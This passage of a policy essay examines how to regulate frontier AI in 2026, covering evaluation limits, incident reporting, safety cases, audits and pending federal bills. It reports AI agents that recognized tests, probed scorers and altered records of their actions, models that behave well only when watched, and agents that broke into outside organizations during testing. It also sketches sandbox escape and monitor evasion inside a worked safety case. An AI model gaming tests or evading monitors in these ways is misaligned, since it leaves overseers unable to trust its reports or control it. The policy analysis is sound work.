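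The opposite mistake is just as serious for a regulator. A model may behave well because it recognizes a test, much as a driver may slow down because she sees a police car. The result then shows how the model acts under observation, but may reveal little about how it acts in ordinary use.

The 3/n rule for trials without a failure shows how much evidence this can destroy. Suppose a model passes n tests without misbehaving, but recognizes a fraction r of them and always behaves well in those. Only the other tests provide evidence about unobserved behavior, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate becomes

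3 / [n × (1 − r)]

After 3,000 clean tests, the ordinary rule gives a bound of one failure in 1,000. If the model recognized 90% of them as tests, the real bound is one in 100. If it recognized all of them, the tests give no bound. Nobody knows precisely what share of tests a model recognizes, and that share may rise as models improve, so running more tests of the same kind may not help.

OpenAI's agents recognized a test, studied how they thought the scorer worked, and tried to alter the record of what they had done. METR found successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its scorers and monitors use. The agents stated their intentions openly in their reasoning, which made them easier to catch. But according to InfoCom, OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models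 become more capable.

Companies can make tests harder to recognize by basing them on real work, but a realistic test is safe only if the sandbox works. Anthropic's test environments contained realistic details, which is one reason its models didn't treat a real company as a sign that something had gone wrong.

### Reporting incidents

Companies can't correct failures they don't know about. Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI identify what its agents had done, and OpenAI's announcement prompted the search that uncovered Anthropic's breaches. Without Hugging Face's announcement, Anthropic's victims might still not know they had been breached.

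METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens more across the major AI companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a procedure for reporting critical safety incidents outside the company. Public databases such as the OECD's can help others learn from incidents, but only if someone discloses them first.

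Voluntary disclosure puts investigators in an awkward position because they depend on companies to invite them. OpenAI invited METR to investigate, chose the dates METR could study, and could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a description of the scope and terms. METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where it noted otherwise. But it admitted that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its judgments about drafting and redactions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, asked for investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the NTSB has after an air crash, and for the law to require this if companies won't grant it.

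Companies also have a reason not to look for failures in their AI systems. A company that searches 141,006 transcripts may find an incident it has to apologize for, and it can avoid that by deleting the transcripts. Lawsuits can strengthen this incentive if liability depends on how many incidents a company has found. Requiring companies to keep records and report serious incidents would make it riskier to stay silent about them, though officials would need a way to check compliance.

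The reporting duty would have to cover near misses. The break-in that OpenAI discovered on July 5 affected the company's own systems, so a rule limited to harm to outsiders would not have covered it. Airlines have to report incidents as well as crashes for this reason. If OpenAI had reported the break-in that week, an outsider could have asked why the tests were about to resume.

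## Requiring evidence of safety before an AI system is released

Incident reports alert officials to a danger only after a model has caused harm or come close to it. An advance rule would require the developer to show that the model is acceptably safe before releasing it. Aircraft engineers do this for software partly by tracing every detailed requirement to the code that meets it. Nobody can do that for a frontier model, so lawmakers have to ask for other evidence.

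### Writing a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. If a company wanted to release an AI agent that repairs its customers' software, a very short safety case might read:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent escapes from its sandbox unnoticed less than once in a million tasks |
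| Argument | For this to happen, the agent has to try, the sandbox has to fail and the monitor has to miss it |
| Evidence | No attempts in 3,000 tests; the sandbox stopped 99 of 100 staged attacks; the monitor caught 95 of 100 staged escapes |
| Weakest step | The sandbox and the monitor fail independently |

The agent did not try to escape in the tests, so by the 3/n rule for trials without a failure, it probably tries on at most one task in 1,000. Combining that rate with the figures for the sandbox and the monitor gives one unnoticed escape in 2 million tasks, which is better than the company claimed.

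But an agent skilled enough to escape the sandbox may also be able to evade the monitor. If the monitor misses every such escape, the rate rises to one in 100,000. If the agent also recognized 90% of the tests and behaved well in those, the rate could be one in 10,000, a hundred times the claimed rate. A reviewer who sees the argument laid out can ask for the missing test of the monitor on agents that have already escaped the sandbox.

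*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes how AI developers have borrowed the safety case. In established industries, engineers start a safety case during design and update it until the product is retired. AI developers mostly use one for the decision to release a finished model, and they treat the model as safe because tests found nothing wrong. Engineers test aircraft engines against bird strikes, but an engine is safe mainly because of how they designed it. The paper also describes a published framework that supports a claim of "no risk" of new cyberattacks with evidence but no argument. In the example above, that would mean listing the 3,000 tests without explaining why they resemble customers' tasks.

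The incidents of 2026 support the main criticism, because the models broke into other organizations during testing, before anyone had to decide whether to release them. In September OpenAI proposed that developers should have to make a safety case before continuing training, which is early enough to cover some of these dangers.

A harder problem is that the company writes its own safety case, and someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected that safety cases harm developers' thinking, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. They agree that a bad one can become "paper safety", a document used to approve the product without proper scrutiny. To avoid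 that, a regulator needs people outside the company with the time and access to challenge the weakest step in its argument.

### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl want regulators to state acceptable risk as a number, which means regulators also have to set the range of inputs it applies to. They describe how testers could check whether a system meets that number. The testers only need to run the system, so the company can keep the system's inner workings secret.

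Testers start with an input that the system handles correctly, such as a picture of a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car. They make many small random changes to it and record the system's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer after each one. If these scores follow a bell curve, sometimes after a mathematical adjustment, the testers can calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did in the sample. They then repeat the process for other inputs and average the results.

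Suppose the scores from 10,000 altered pictures average 20%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the car fails to brake if a score passes 50%. A score of 50% is six standard deviations above the average, and on a bell curve a score higher than that occurs about once in a billion times. The testers seem to have learned this from 10,000 pictures, when it would otherwise take 3 billion.

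This result depends on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the highest observed score. If one altered picture in 100,000 contained a kind of glare that always makes the system fail, the true failure rate would be 10,000 times the calculated one. A sample of 10,000 pictures would have about a 90% chance of containing no pictures with that glare.

Levy and Perl report that the method came within 1% of the exact answer on networks of about 300 neurons, small enough for an exhaustive count. They acknowledge that the bell curve doesn't fit some kinds of input, such as random typing errors in text given to a language model. Averaging over pictures also introduces a margin of error. Under the inequality they use, the margin for n pictures is about 1.2/√n at 95% confidence, so a margin of one in 1,000 requires about 1.5 million pictures.

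Even a sound certificate covers only inputs like those in the test. Suppose testers correctly find that a chatbot fails on no more than one ordinary request in 10,000. After release, one request in 100 comes from people trying to misuse it, and a tenth of those attempts succeed. The chatbot now fails about once in 1,000 requests, ten times the certified limit.

Levy and Perl's method doesn't cover deliberate attacks. They also cite research in which small changes in a prompt's wording or format switched leading models between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5% to 20%. Certification is therefore more promising for a narrow system such as an automatic brake, because engineers can describe the roads and weather it will operate in, while nobody can draw a representative sample of what people will ask a general-purpose model to do next year.

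### Auditing the company

An outside auditor can also examine the company that produced the evidence, using records the public can't see to check whether the company does what it says. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods designed to work even if someone is trying to deceive them.

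How much access an auditor has matters when checking a claim such as "we monitor our agents". OpenAI had monitors, but they weren't running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. An auditor who spent a week reading policies might have missed this, while one with continuous access to the logs could have seen it.

Continuous verification may become harder as models improve. Nat Purser works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), she says that more powerful models are harder to oversee, and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do.

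Auditors also need a reason to be strict. Under the steamboat law of 1838, owners paid the people who inspected their boilers. An AI company that chooses and pays its own auditor can likewise replace one that asks awkward questions. A regulator could assign the auditors itself, or license them and revoke the licenses of lenient ones.

### The rules in December 2026

No American federal law yet requires evidence that an AI system is safe before it is released. At the start of June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The reviews now work much like approvals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already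 does.

In May, while the White House was still considering the reviews, Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already testing models, but only under voluntary agreements with their developers. If companies do wait for informal clearance, it has more force than Hatheway feared. But they have no published criteria to meet, and the public can't tell what officials checked.

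The White House accord of September 29 is also voluntary, and a company that misses one of its deadlines will face embarrassment but no legal penalty. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Hashim and colleagues report that the companies have until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a White House statement with two further commitments. The companies are to announce a timetable by December 31 for technical controls that keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, and they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027.

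Some states and the European Union have binding rules. Tam, in *United States*, gives the main duties and starting dates for the states.

| Place | Main duty for developers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | January 2026 |
| New York | Publish safety plans and report incidents under the RAISE Act | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Undergo an independent audit of compliance every year | 2028 |
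| European Union | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

None of these laws makes a developer wait for an official's approval. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for the largest companies. The European Commission has much stronger powers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

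The state laws are weak on near misses. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that they generally count an incident as critical only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer. If an agent broke into its own developer's systems and hurt nobody, the incident could fall outside these laws, even though it might give the best warning of a later attack. A federal draft from June 2026 didn't require actual harm.

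### Three federal bills

Congress has three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to Targeted News Service. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Jay Obernolte introduced in July. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

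| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organizations |
| How a release is blocked | The regulator withholds approval | The Secretary of Commerce forbids it | The government acts against a dangerous model |
| What standard applies | The conditions for a license | Safety standards set by the government | No binding federal standard |

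Only MONITOR is a full approval regime. Under the SAFE draft, the Secretary would have to step in to stop a model, so a dangerous one could be released if the review were slow, as could happen with drugs under American law before 1962. The draft reduces this risk by putting evaluators inside the company before the model is ready.

The SAFE draft would also let CAISI limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities and require people to stay meaningfully involved in developing them, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs promises civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models, and says states could adopt stronger protections.

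Who should do the testing depends partly on how many companies need it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a plan that relies on private assessors, points out that there are only about five frontier developers. At that scale, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of assessors. But CAISI can enforce a requirement to pass government tests only as far as its staff and tools allow. If testing one model takes ten people two months and CAISI has 20 qualified people, it can test at most 12 models a year. Private assessors could add capacity, although they might have to hire from the same small group of experts.

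An approval rule that applies only to public release wouldn't have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them. The SAFE draft would require tests before internal use as well.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, shows how easily lawmakers can miss this point. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order powerful systems to be slowed or shut down, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill might not have applied to the attack, because it covers only systems that companies offer to others and only incidents outside structured testing.

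Definitions of harm can leave gaps too. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Trahan and Obernolte introduced it in July, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If a model helped 1,000 criminals injure one person each, none of those incidents would reach the threshold. The definition suits a rule about disasters, but other laws would have to cover widespread smaller harms.

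### The case for approval

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI regulation to follow the example of aviation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarizes the outline of possible legislation he published on November 30. Developers would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

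Competition is one of the best arguments for a common rule. A company that holds back a model it has doubts about for three months may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so even a cautious company has a reason to hurry. If every company has to pass the same review, caution puts each of them at less of a disadvantage. Hatheway adds that without such a rule, the public depends on the discretion of a few executives, as it did when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview.

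Requiring approval before release also makes the company produce the evidence of safety. Developers know more about their models than regulators do, which is an argument for liability, but a regulator that can withhold approval has a way to get that knowledge. A regulator that must prove a danger before it can act may never see the test results it needs.

In aviation, officials can ground a fleet, investigators can investigate without the manufacturer's permission, and airlines report incidents even when nobody is harmed. AI regulators could copy all of these practices now. They can't usefully copy aviation's one-in-a-billion safety limit, because nobody could show that a model meets it.

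Anthropic could gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford, so its proposals deserve scrutiny. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (October 2026) criticized a leaked draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. He thought the draft was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make preventing a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. Amodei's November outline does include a power to block models.

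Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think even that is too weak and want a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because AI can bring great benefits.

### Objections to an approval regime

Dean Ball, who favors light regulation, objects to the scope of approval regimes. A medicine has a stated purpose, but people use a general-purpose model for everything from homework to writing software. A broad rule could require officials to judge much of the economy's software, while a narrow one could miss the dangerous models.

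A cost threshold partly answers this objection. The Kill Switch Act covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if the company offers them to others, earned at least $500 million the previous year. This would exempt nearly every software company. But such thresholds go out of date. If the price of computing halves every two years, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost $25 million in four years, and an equally dangerous model will fall below the threshold. The regulator therefore needs authority to include cheaper models once tests show that they have dangerous abilities.

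Ball also worries about concentrating power in the officials who decide. An administration that can block a company's main product could demand favors for approval, or delay a rival of a company it likes. This objection is serious, and none of the testing methods above removes it. Lawmakers can limit the danger by requiring written reasons, setting deadlines and letting companies appeal to a court. These protections have to work quickly, because a company that wins its appeal after two years has already lost the market for that model.

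His complaint about unpublished criteria applies most strongly to the current informal system. A company can't design a model to meet a test it hasn't seen, and has nothing definite to appeal against if officials object. A law with published standards would be an improvement even for people who dislike requiring approval. The revised FRONTIER Act has the same problem, because it would let the government block models without binding standards for what is safe enough. The original bill at least tied the power to suspend or restrict development to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

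Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, doubts that drug-style approval fits AI. He and Carson Ezell explain why in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). A drug is a fixed product, but developers keep changing their models, and customers connect them to new tools. Several companies may train, modify and sell the same system, so it can be hard to say who should apply for approval. Risks can also spread from one system or user to others, whereas a bad medicine mainly harms the people who take it.

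A rule can deal with some of these problems by approving a model for a particular set of tools and requiring a new review for major changes. But it is hard to define a major change. CrowdStrike's certified program crashed because of a small data file that its certification tests had never covered. Reviewing every change will slow down security repairs, but a regulator that reviews only new models may miss a change that makes an old one dangerous. The rule could let developers make small changes without a new review if they report them and automatically repeat the most important tests.

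Carpenter and Ezell's most fundamental objection is that nobody knows the possible harms well enough to design a trial around them. Researchers running a drug trial can count how many patients recover or die. Because the disasters feared from AI have never happened, a regulator has to rely on indirect measures, such as whether a model can find security flaws.

This uncertainty makes the cost of approval hard to justify by calculation. If a three-month review delays benefits worth $1 billion a month, it must lower the probability of a $1 trillion disaster by at least 0.3 percentage points to justify a cost of $3 billion. Nobody can measure a change that small. A short review of the few most capable models is easier to defend than a long review of many, because it needs to prevent less harm to justify its cost.

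Carpenter and Ezell warn against applying approval requirements simplistically, but they don't reject them outright. They suggest that governments learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests. A government could begin with compulsory audits and reports, then require approval only for abilities that testers know how to measure.

### Waiting 18 months

Under the SAFE draft, the Secretary of Commerce would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency halts, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. Hashim calls the delay the draft's biggest problem.

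Eighteen months is a long time in AI development. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and less than six months later, in September, OpenAI was reported to have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Even if the length of the tasks that models can complete doubled only every six months, it would grow eightfold before most of the rules applied. Standards written at the start of the delay might test for abilities that every model has by the end. A committee that worked as slowly as aviation's couldn't keep up.

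Some delay is still necessary because the regulator has to hire evaluators, write standards and set up an appeals process. Rushing the standards could lead it to block safe models or approve dangerous ones. Starting approvals with too few staff would also hold up releases without improving safety.

Congress may add a longer delay. Obernolte and Trahan took seven weeks to turn their June draft into the FRONTIER Act, which is fast for Congress, but the bill hasn't become law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. President Trump has resisted anything that might hold back the industry. Overriding a veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted, so even with every Democrat in favor, an override would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and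 11 in the Senate.

Lawmakers could put some measures into effect sooner than others. Companies already have records of their tests, so within weeks of passing a law, Congress could require them to preserve those records and report serious near misses. Government evaluators could get access as soon as CAISI had people to send. Their findings would help officials write the release standards and give the Secretary some evidence for deciding when to use the emergency power.
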